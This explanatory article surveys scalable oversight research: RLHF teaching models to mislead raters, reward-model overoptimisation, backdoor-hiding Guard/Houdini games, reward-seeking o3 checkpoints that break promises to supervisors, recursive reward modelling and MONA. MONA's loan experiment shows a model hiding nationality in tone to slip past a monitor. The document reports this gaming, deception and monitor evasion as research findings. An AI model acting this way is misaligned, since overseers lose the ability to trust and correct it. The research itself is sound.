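# Which AI safety arguments depend on the overseer being smarter than the agent

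## What does it mean for an overseer to be smarter than the agent?

Many proposals for building safe AI rely on an overseer, which is a person, an AI, or a combination of the two that evaluates the behaviour of another AI system, the agent, and supplies its training signal or corrections. These proposals usually come with a guarantee, either a theorem or an informal argument, that the agent will behave safely or correctly if certain conditions hold. One of those conditions is often about relative ability. Some guarantees require the overseer to be more capable than the agent, others require two equally capable AIs, and a few are meant to hold even when the overseer is less capable. The capability gap is the difference in ability between agent and overseer, and the gap is reversed when the agent is more capable.

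### Training from an overseer's evaluations

Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For example, an agent that writes computer programs produces several for the same problem, and a person rates them. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the developer trains a separate model, called the reward model, to predict them. The agent then writes many more programs, the reward model scores each one, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the agent to make high-scoring kinds of program more probable. The person's opinion is the only source of information about correctness in this process.

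*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) gives an example of how that opinion can go wrong. The task is to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a directory called "/safedir". The obvious solution checks whether the file's path starts with those characters. But the path of a directory called "/safedir-private" starts with them too, so the function will also open files there. A rater who knows this will mark the program down, but one who doesn't will try a couple of ordinary paths, see the right results and give a high score. Training then makes the insecure version more likely. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the overseer did not intend and would reject if they understood it, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

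*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured the effect with real evaluators. It distinguished whether a program is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and the automatic score that training uses in place of that person. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output, and problems had 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, people checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests, so the training score gave full marks to programs that passed the two simplest tests. Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run the code.

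Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs written before training and 47.9% of those written after. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, since they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540). The trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, which led the students to read less and test more, and training had rewarded passing simple tests. The two-test score was cruder than a learned reward model, but it correlated with the students' ratings (0.59) almost as well as those ratings correlated with one another (0.63). Training against true correctness instead produced better programs that misled people far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the evaluation rather than the optimisation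 procedure.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to keep supervision accurate on tasks the overseer could not judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) traces how the definition has changed, from making effective use of limited human oversight in 2016 to supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines the two, defining the problem as giving accurate feedback although human judges have limited skill and limited time. Calling an overseer "smarter" than the agent can mean that it has more skill, more time, or some other advantage.

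### Four meanings of "smarter"

In the plainest sense, an overseer is smarter than the agent if it is better at the task, for example if it could write a better program or find a better chess move.

Information is what each party knows about the case at hand. *The End of Code Review* (2026) points out that a programmer reviewing a change reads a diff, the list of altered lines, whereas an AI agent can read the full file, the test suite and the history of every function involved. An overseer may be more skilled than the agent and still know less about the case, which is part of the difficulty that Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes.

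Computing time, or thinking time for a person, is another separate factor. Wen and colleagues also ran their experiment on questions about long passages of text. People working without a time limit produced the answer key, while evaluators with three minutes per question misjudged more than 40% of the model's answers even before RLHF.

Finally there is skill at judging other people's work, which sometimes needs less than producing the work does. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured it separately from general ability. They had language models play games in which one model, the Guard, tries to catch or contain another, the Houdini. In one game the Houdini hides a backdoor in a program and the Guard inspects the code. Each model gets one rating as Guard and another as Houdini, on the Elo scale familiar from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and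 H the Houdini's, the Guard's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time, and one rated 200 points higher wins about 76%. General ability affects the result only through the two ratings, G and H. Engels and colleagues model each rating as rising linearly with general ability between two thresholds. Below the first, a model cannot play the game at all, and above the second, extra ability does not raise its rating. The slope differs between games and between the two roles. A Guard with less general ability than its opponent can therefore be the favourite in one game and lose badly in another.

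Chess offers a human case. In June 2005 an online tournament allowed players to consult any computer or person. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) records that two American amateurs with modest club ratings won it, against a field that included grandmasters some 1,000 rating points stronger who also had computers. Either amateur would almost certainly have lost to the engines he was using. In their own account, ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), the pair credit their opening preparation and their knowledge of how each engine evaluates particular kinds of position. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed them separately and compared the engines' evaluations. In their one win of the final, they chose not to play the move that nearly every engine ranked first. Preparation clearly contributed to the tournament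 win, so the result is not a clean measure of judging skill. The advantage also didn't last. In a 2017 freestyle event, an engine on its own came first and the best human-and-engine entry came third.

Judging a piece of work also differs from judging whoever produced it. *Deception Chess* describes a single game in which a weak player had three stronger advisers, two of whom were secretly working against him. He beat the computer opponent and found it much easier to evaluate moves than to think of them. But he assigned a 70% probability to one of the deceptive advisers being the honest one.

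Nick Leeson, head trader in Singapore for the British merchant bank Barings, caused the bank's collapse by hiding losses in a secret account. They had reached £827 million by February 1995. He was losing money, so superior trading skill cannot explain why nobody stopped him. He could hide the losses because he also controlled the back office, which processed the paperwork for his own trades. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that the bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up that role (Hansard, 1995). The auditors did not need to be better traders than Leeson to see the problem, but Barings failed to act on their advice. Some data on the secret account reached London, where no one analysed it, and the external auditor in Singapore considered the controls satisfactory. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the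 Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the official inquiry blamed people not doing their jobs properly and rejected the complexity of the business as an explanation.

Experimental results also depend on whether the overseer lacks skill or information. In debate, two AIs argue for different answers in front of a judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) separates debates in which the judge is a weaker model from debates in which the judge is equally capable but cannot see the relevant text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the judge lacked information, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone. Results were mixed on mathematics, coding and other tasks where the judge was not missing information. A method's success with an overseer who lacks information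 is therefore weak evidence that it will work with one who lacks skill.

### Testing a safety argument

Four questions bring out what an argument assumes about relative ability:

1. What does it guarantee?
2. Which ability does it compare, and between which parties?
3. Do its authors state that comparison?
4. What follows if the comparison is reversed?

In the code-rating example, the hoped-for guarantee is that the agent learns to write programs people actually want. This depends on how the rater's skill at judging programs in the time available compares with the agent's skill at producing programs that look right. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, calling RLHF "fundamentally limited by the capacity of humans to correctly evaluate model output". The students accepted 47.9% of wrong programs, which is a fair indication of what happens when raters lack that capacity.

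An argument can show that the overseer is stronger than one system but depend on the overseer being stronger than a different one. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, discusses a scheme in which a model learns to imitate a person assisted by an earlier version of the model, and the assisted person inspects the model for deception. The overseer is always at least as strong as the target that the model imitates. But Hubinger points out that the model might become stronger than its target, for instance by compressing what the target does into something more efficient. Even an overseer who stayed stronger than the model could miss its deception if hiding deception is easier than finding it.

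The answers sort arguments into three classes. A stronger-overseer argument holds only while the overseer exceeds the agent in the relevant ability. An equal-overseer argument needs an AI on the overseer's side that matches the agent, usually to find flaws in the agent's work. A weaker-overseer argument is meant to hold even when the agent exceeds the overseer, but it still requires some minimum competence. For example, the debate proposal from Buhl and colleagues assumes that humans reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge. One proposal can belong to different classes for different abilities. Debate, for instance, may work with a weak judge but need evenly matched debaters.

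### Three ways to degrade

When an assumption about ability fails, the mildest outcome is that the agent becomes less useful but stays safe. One assumption in Buhl and colleagues' protocol fails this way. It requires that small changes in the probabilities of intermediate claims do not greatly change the final result. When that is not true, the protocol returns no answer, so users lose some help but do not get a false answer.

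A visible failure is one that the overseer can notice and respond to. Before RLHF, the wrong programs in Wen and colleagues' study typically failed the first test a student wrote. After RLHF, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests, and the student approved them. Such a failure is silent, meaning that the overseer cannot notice it because they rate the bad behaviour as good. It was silent only to the students, since the researchers had the full set of tests and could see it.

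*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for whole research programmes. A team that uses AI agents to work out how to make the next AI system safe may fail to find a method and know that it has failed. It may also produce a convincing safety assessment with an undetected error, and confidently release a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to make the second outcome more likely, because it removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Other sciences correct such mistakes through later experiments, but a dangerous AI system could do harm before the mistake is corrected.

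Studying silent failure therefore requires someone more capable than the overseer. "Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models" (2022) proposes "sandwiching" experiments, in which non-experts try to get good behaviour out of a model that knows more than they do. Experts who took no part in that effort then check the result. The design depends on experts who can still judge the task.

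### The reversed gap today

On some tasks, AI already outperforms most of the people who check its work. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, then compared how well AI critics and other contractors found them. The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but the critics caught substantially more of the bugs. The researchers thought some people could surely do better, but these reviewers were representative of those who supplied ChatGPT's training data. The critics also found hundreds of errors in training data that raters had marked "flawless".

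That was in 2024, with models now long out of date, but the lead is still uneven. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, finds that the best systems catch about a third of known defects, and recommends that they assist human reviewers but not decide alone what gets merged. One product's comments were useful 78.0% of the time, but it found only 8.1% of the defects, so helpful-sounding reviews are poor evidence of detection. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor issues but did not help them find more of the serious ones. An AI reviewer can miss most defects and still outperform the person assigned to check it, so these findings don't rule out a reversed gap.

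Human overseers may have fallen furthest behind in having enough time to review the agent's work. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review long before its difficulty does. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also report that there is no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production.

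## What happens to reward modelling when the agent outgrows its evaluator?

Reward modelling helps an evaluator who lacks time more than one who lacks skill. The reward model can mispredict the evaluator's judgement, and even when it predicts correctly, the evaluator can be wrong about the agent's behaviour.

### How comparisons become a reward

Evaluators usually compare answers instead of scoring them. They see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of such choices, assumes that every answer has a true reward R, and that the evaluator prefers answer i to answer j with probability

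1 / (1 + exp(−(R_i − R_j)/s)).

Here s is the amount of noise in the evaluator's choices. If s is 1, an answer that is one point better wins 73% of its comparisons, and an answer three points better wins 95%. The Elo formula for Guards and Houdinis has the same form.

Nobody observes the true rewards, so the developer estimates them with a reward model. This is a language model modified to output a single number, then trained so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer can then optimise against the reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the agent writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to update the agent itself.

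The formula treats an evaluator's mistakes as random and assumes that they become rarer as the difference in quality grows. But an evaluator who consistently prefers a confident tone makes systematic mistakes. The reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores, and more comparisons from the same person will only make its estimate of that preference more precise.

### The premise that judging is easier than doing

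*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train agents that outperform people. The aim was for agents to find solutions like Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016 and which no human would have recommended. The method is therefore meant to work even when the person evaluating the agent is worse at the task. It assumes that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". In Go, for example, a person can see who won without being able to find a move like Move 37.

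Leike and colleagues support the second assumption with an analogy from complexity theory. Finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take exponential time with known algorithms, but checking a proposed trip is quick. They make an exception for yes-or-no questions, which may be as hard to check as to answer, though they expect checking to be easier again if the user also asks for an explanation.

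The assumption compares how hard two tasks are for the same person, but training depends on how that person's ability to judge work compares with the agent's ability to produce wrong work that passes. In the round-trip problem, the check is complete, so the person can reject every false trip however capable the agent is. A few tests on a program like the "/safedir" one are not complete. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at finding wrong programs that pass those tests, while the rater stays the same.

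The 2018 paper comes close to stating this condition. It says that unaided humans cannot use reward modelling for some tasks, such as those involving machine code, the activations inside a neural network, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear only later. It also says that exploitation of the reward model may be the method's greatest weakness. Reward modelling allows the overseer to be worse than the agent at doing the task, but still requires the overseer to be better at judging it.

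### Optimising too hard against a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when the reward model mispredicts the evaluator. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements required, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human evaluator. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, were trained on those labels. The study then optimised GPT-3-era language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored their answers.

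They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a measure of how far the agent's distribution of answers has moved from where it started. It is zero if nothing has changed. An agent that always gives an answer it used to give one time in a hundred has moved by log 100, or about 4.6. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R followed

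R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The score is zero for the original agent, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives d = 1.18 and a gold score of 0.83. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when d = 2, which takes about 147 answers. With 60,000 answers, d reaches 3.16 and the gold score falls to 0.66, lower than with 10 answers, even though the proxy score rises throughout.

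Larger reward models had a smaller β. Halving β in the example doubles the peak score and moves it from d = 2 to d = 4. Reaching d = 4 would take about 24 million answers. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For instance, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall on its own. If the proxy were equal to the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the apparent gain would be false, but the true score would keep rising.

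"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao et al., 2022) reports evidence against the idea that a more capable agent will always exploit its evaluator more. Gao et al. optimised agents with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model, then scored them with a "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The larger agent gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. However, they tried only two sizes and thought that neither agent was capable enough to manipulate the reward model on purpose. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once agents could.

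This is now a historical result about small models, but later work has extended it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable improvement grew roughly as

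√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They also proved an upper limit of this form for a simplified model, and it applies however the developer fits the reward model. Comparisons carry information only about the answers they include, and the best of M random draws improves very slowly as M grows. Taken literally, doubling the improvement that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about a trillion.

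Aouad and colleagues found the same growth law when labels contained Bradley-Terry noise, so an evaluator's random errors are manageable. Neither they nor Gao and colleagues tested systematic errors, because both studies treated the gold model as right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their 2022 paper and cite an experiment in which a simulated robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

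### When the evaluator is wrong

Researchers who experiment with real evaluators have to deal with that second kind of error. In the reading half of Wen and colleagues' study, the model chose between the correct answer to a question about a passage and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then decided which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model against a reward model built for this task and another against one built from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between chatbot answers.

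Training barely changed how often answers were correct with either reward model. But the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general one, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The trained models invented quotations and statistics, or argued consistently where the original model had contradicted itself. A detector that reads a model's internal activations had been almost perfect at catching a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance here.

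These numbers need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The agent saw a passage cut so short that 86–88% of questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the agent ended up picking the same letter about 98% of the time.

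They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full story to both sides and switching to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the new model but cut the passages again, though the agent then learned very little. They tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and programs could not exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.

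So the study is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It is better evidence about an extreme case in which neither the agent nor the reward model can tell what is true, so the agent can only optimise for persuasion. The rerun suggests that training can favour honest work when the agent is capable of it and the reward model has the means to recognise it.

Other results are also mixed. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In the paper's shopping-assistant test, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). But *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found no such growth when it trained models to write programs against incomplete tests. The rate of wrongly rewarded programs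 reached its long-run level within the first training steps and then stayed flat over the period measured. A review of all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs from one family of models found that nearly half contained real bugs. The models had produced the same wrong programs before training, so the weak tests seem to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones.

### Agents that aim at the grader

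Those programs could have passed weak tests by luck. A more capable agent might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tests for this. Such behaviour is hard to detect because an agent trying to please its grader behaves exactly like one trying to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

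To test whether a model gives more weight to its grader or its users, researchers changed its beliefs about what each prefers. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. None of the documents showed an AI acting on these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader than to the users. To check the method, the researchers applied it to other models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but it often failed for a model trained to please users.

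The main subjects were four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little.

In a further test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

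This evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and concluded that none accounted for the trend. They also applied the method to an open model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

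An agent can be reward-seeking without being more capable than its evaluator, but reward-seeking changes what happens once it is. A reward-seeker will exploit any blind spot it finds in the evaluator, whereas an agent that cares about the task has no particular reason to look for one. The evaluator sees no sign of the problem at either stage, because the agent behaves as wanted while it is less capable, and afterwards the evaluator cannot distinguish the agent's behaviour from what it wanted.

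### Giving the evaluator AI assistants

Leike and colleagues propose recursive reward modelling for tasks that people cannot judge. The user trains a first agent, A₁, on a task they can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps them evaluate a second agent, A₂, on a harder task, and the process repeats for still harder tasks. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, for instance, the user might rely on assistants they have already trained by reward modelling to summarise the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as a form of iterated amplification, in which an overseer gains ability by consulting AI assistants.

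The argument works like a proof by induction. The user can judge A₁. If A₁ is trustworthy, the user can judge A₂ with its help, and if A₂ is trustworthy too, it can help judge A₃. For a step to work, the assistant's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The assistant must also do that task as intended, which depends on how well the user judged it one level down. Finally, the parts of the evaluation that the user delegates have to cover everything that matters. If an agent writes a novel and nobody checks whether it plagiarises another book, training can reward plagiarism.

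Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from level to level. If each level passed on 95% of what the user intended and nothing corrected the loss, about 60% would remain after ten levels. They suggest that several assistants checking one another might reduce errors, in which case a longer chain need not be worse.

Critiques are the simplest kind of assistance. An assistant reports a flaw in the agent's plan, and the user decides whether the flaw is real. This is easier for the user than searching the plan themselves, but the assistant now has to find any serious flaw the agent has hidden, and it may miss one if it is much less capable than the agent. A report of no flaws can then leave the user more confident in a bad plan than they would have been without the assistant.

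*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a blog post by Leike, reports that AI critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found unaided. Leike took this as a sign that useful assistance is easier to build than he had thought, since the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people. He also allowed that the labellers may not have been very careful. The post discusses the discriminator-critique gap, which is how much better a model is at recognising a bad answer than at explaining what is wrong with it. When the gap is large, some of what the assistant knows doesn't reach the user. Later results on AI assistance are mixed. AI critics caught more inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, but AI code reviewers find a low share of known defects.

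*Evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward* tested assistance for overseers whose weaknesses were known exactly, using a word game based on Codenames and simulated overseers that made particular kinds of mistake. The right technique could compensate fully for some flaws. In one case, assistance narrowed what the overseer had to do well. Success no longer depended on the overseer reading and predicting correctly, but it did depend on how often and how badly the overseer erred at a remaining task.

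Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hope to narrow the gap between evaluator and agent further. They hypothesise that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, so a person might oversee very capable systems by judging critiques of critiques rather than the work itself. This extends the 2018 premise to critiques and depends on the same condition, that the person is better at judging the last critique than the AI is at making a bad one look good.

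Recursive reward modelling therefore still depends on the overseer being stronger than the agent, but the overseer is now a team made up of a person and AI assistants. The person can fall far behind the newest agent as long as the team remains better at judging than the agent is at deceiving it.

### Can the evaluator keep up?

An obvious way to keep the evaluator ahead is to continue training it while the agent trains. Leike and colleagues recommended this in 2018, after experiments with Atari games in which agents learned to exploit a reward model that no longer received updates. The predicted score kept climbing while the real game score collapsed. Using the reinforcement learning curve, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold score increases by βd log k if the developer collects new labels and retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, an agent that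 reaches d = 7.4 against a fixed reward model has the same gold score as when it started. Four rounds of labelling would raise that score by 5.1 standard deviations. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant from round to round, and it cannot hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

Some researchers want to update the evaluator automatically as the agent improves. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) object that self-improving systems usually improve against a fixed test, which may stop being valid as they get better. Their system evolves agents and evaluators together. University of Cambridge's *Who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) compares this approach to good teaching, in which the teacher keeps the level steady until the pupil masters it and then raises it. Another reason to expect the evaluator to match the agent is that a reward model is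 itself a language model, so a developer can make it as large as the agent.

Making the reward model larger doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the model still learns what is good from somebody's labels. Retraining corrects its errors about what the evaluator would approve, but not the evaluator's own errors, which the model may learn more faithfully as it improves. A strong reward model can sometimes do better than its labels, though weak-to-strong experiments have found less improvement of this kind in reward modelling than in other tasks. An evaluator that generates its own harder tests has a related problem, because many different standards fit the examples people originally approved, and nothing in the process identifies the standard they meant.

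The two sides also disagree about whether the evaluator is competing with the agent or with the training process. If the threat is an agent that plans to deceive, a smarter evaluator with access to the agent's reasoning might catch the plan. But training favours whatever scores well, so the agent can come to exploit a flaw in the evaluator without ever thinking about deception, which leaves no plan to catch. Defenders of joint training reply that training changes an agent gradually, so an evaluator helped by a recent version of the agent could inspect each step and stop training before an exploit takes hold. This depends on progress staying gradual and on the evaluator recognising exploits.

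How reward modelling degrades depends on whether the reward model or the evaluator's judgement fails first. If the reward model fails while the evaluator's judgement is still good, anyone who reads a sample of the agent's work can see the failure, and new labels can fix it. Once the evaluator's judgement fails, the sample looks fine, and the developer sees rewards and human approval rise whether the run succeeds or fails.

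## How much foresight does myopic training need from the overseer?

Reward modelling lets an agent find its own way to a high score, even by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Another approach limits the agent to actions whose value its overseer can foresee. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action after long thought, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. When it plays chess, it chooses the move its overseer would think best, which may not be the move most likely to win.

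Christiano observed that the less capable of the agent and overseer limits the quality of these decisions, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, a weak agent overseen by a grandmaster still plays weakly because it can't work out what the grandmaster would approve of, while a superhuman agent overseen by a club player plays moves that a club player would admire. Christiano concluded that an agent cleverer than its overseer expected would merely fail to use all its intelligence. He thought developers could fix this by trial and error, making the agent and overseer more capable together.

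This is right if the overseer's only mistake is to undervalue good actions. But suppose the overseer also overvalues a bad one:

| Plan | True value | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 6 | 6 |
| Brilliant but opaque | 9 | 4 |
| Subtly harmful | −10 | 8 |

An agent that can think only of the simple plan takes it. A cleverer agent that also thinks of the brilliant plan still takes the simple one, so its extra ability is wasted, as Christiano said. An even cleverer agent that also thinks of the harmful plan takes that one, because by searching more widely it has found the overseer's mistake.

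Christiano recognised this problem and suggested making the agent's reasoning approval-directed too. An agent that took only the mental steps its overseer would endorse would not search for plans that the overseer misjudges. However, the overseer would then have to judge the agent's thoughts as well as its actions, and may understand the thoughts less well.

Even an overseer who knows more than the agent has to rate options carefully. In another of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always gives the best option 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives a detour 0.9 and a fatal crossing −1,000, the expected rating of crossing falls to about −9 and the agent takes the detour.

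### Optimising one step at a time

Myopic training turns this idea into a form of reinforcement learning. The developer reinforces each action based only on its immediate evaluation, not on its later consequences. Rating a chatbot's replies one at a time already comes close to this. But most useful tasks take many steps, and an agent never rewarded for later success may not learn to prepare for it.

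Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, get around this by having the overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the overseer estimates how much the agent's action will help with the rest of the task, and adds that estimate to the immediate reward. Let r_t be the reward at step t, A_t the overseer's approval, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When the agent chooses its action at step t, training pushes it to maximise the expected value of

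r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + … in ordinary reinforcement learning, and

r_t + A_t in MONA.

The later rewards in the first formula are ones the agent actually receives, so training can find successful plans that nobody anticipated. The second formula accounts for the future only through the overseer's prediction.

For example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives thorough tests 1.0 and trivial tests 0.8, since the trivial ones are correct but not very useful. The program's mark is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes. The agent's best program earns 0.7 against thorough tests, while a fake program earns 1.0 against trivial ones.

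Without discounting, and with the overseer's mark included in the reward, the total is 1.0 + 0.7 = 1.7 for thorough tests and 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8 for trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA compares only 1.0 with 0.8 at the first step, so the agent learns to write thorough tests and then the best program it can. Farquhar and colleagues call the first outcome a multi-step reward hack, meaning that it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Here the fake program fails unless the agent has already written trivial tests.

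MONA can also miss good moves that the overseer undervalues. Suppose a familiar move in a board game leads to a win 60% of the time and a strange one 80% of the time, but the overseer predicts 60% and 30%. After enough games, ordinary reinforcement learning finds the strange move. MONA trains the agent on the overseer's predictions instead, so the agent learns the familiar move. MONA would probably have missed AlphaGo's Move 37 for the same reason.

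### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. Two of the settings were two-step tasks for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that is now well out of date.

The first experiment resembled the example above. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for correctness but not coverage. The model then wrote a program and was rewarded mainly for passing those tests, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model it was a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, on an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA-trained model wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the models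 given ordinary training earned more of the reward they were trained on, but the MONA-trained models' programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. In the data, the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while the applicant's cash flow indicated the correct decision only 70% of the time. With +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model given ordinary training scored higher than that and almost never triggered the monitor, because it had learned to describe the same finances in a more negative tone when the applicant was English. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced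 its performance. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

The monitor mattered less than it seems. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinarily trained model still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

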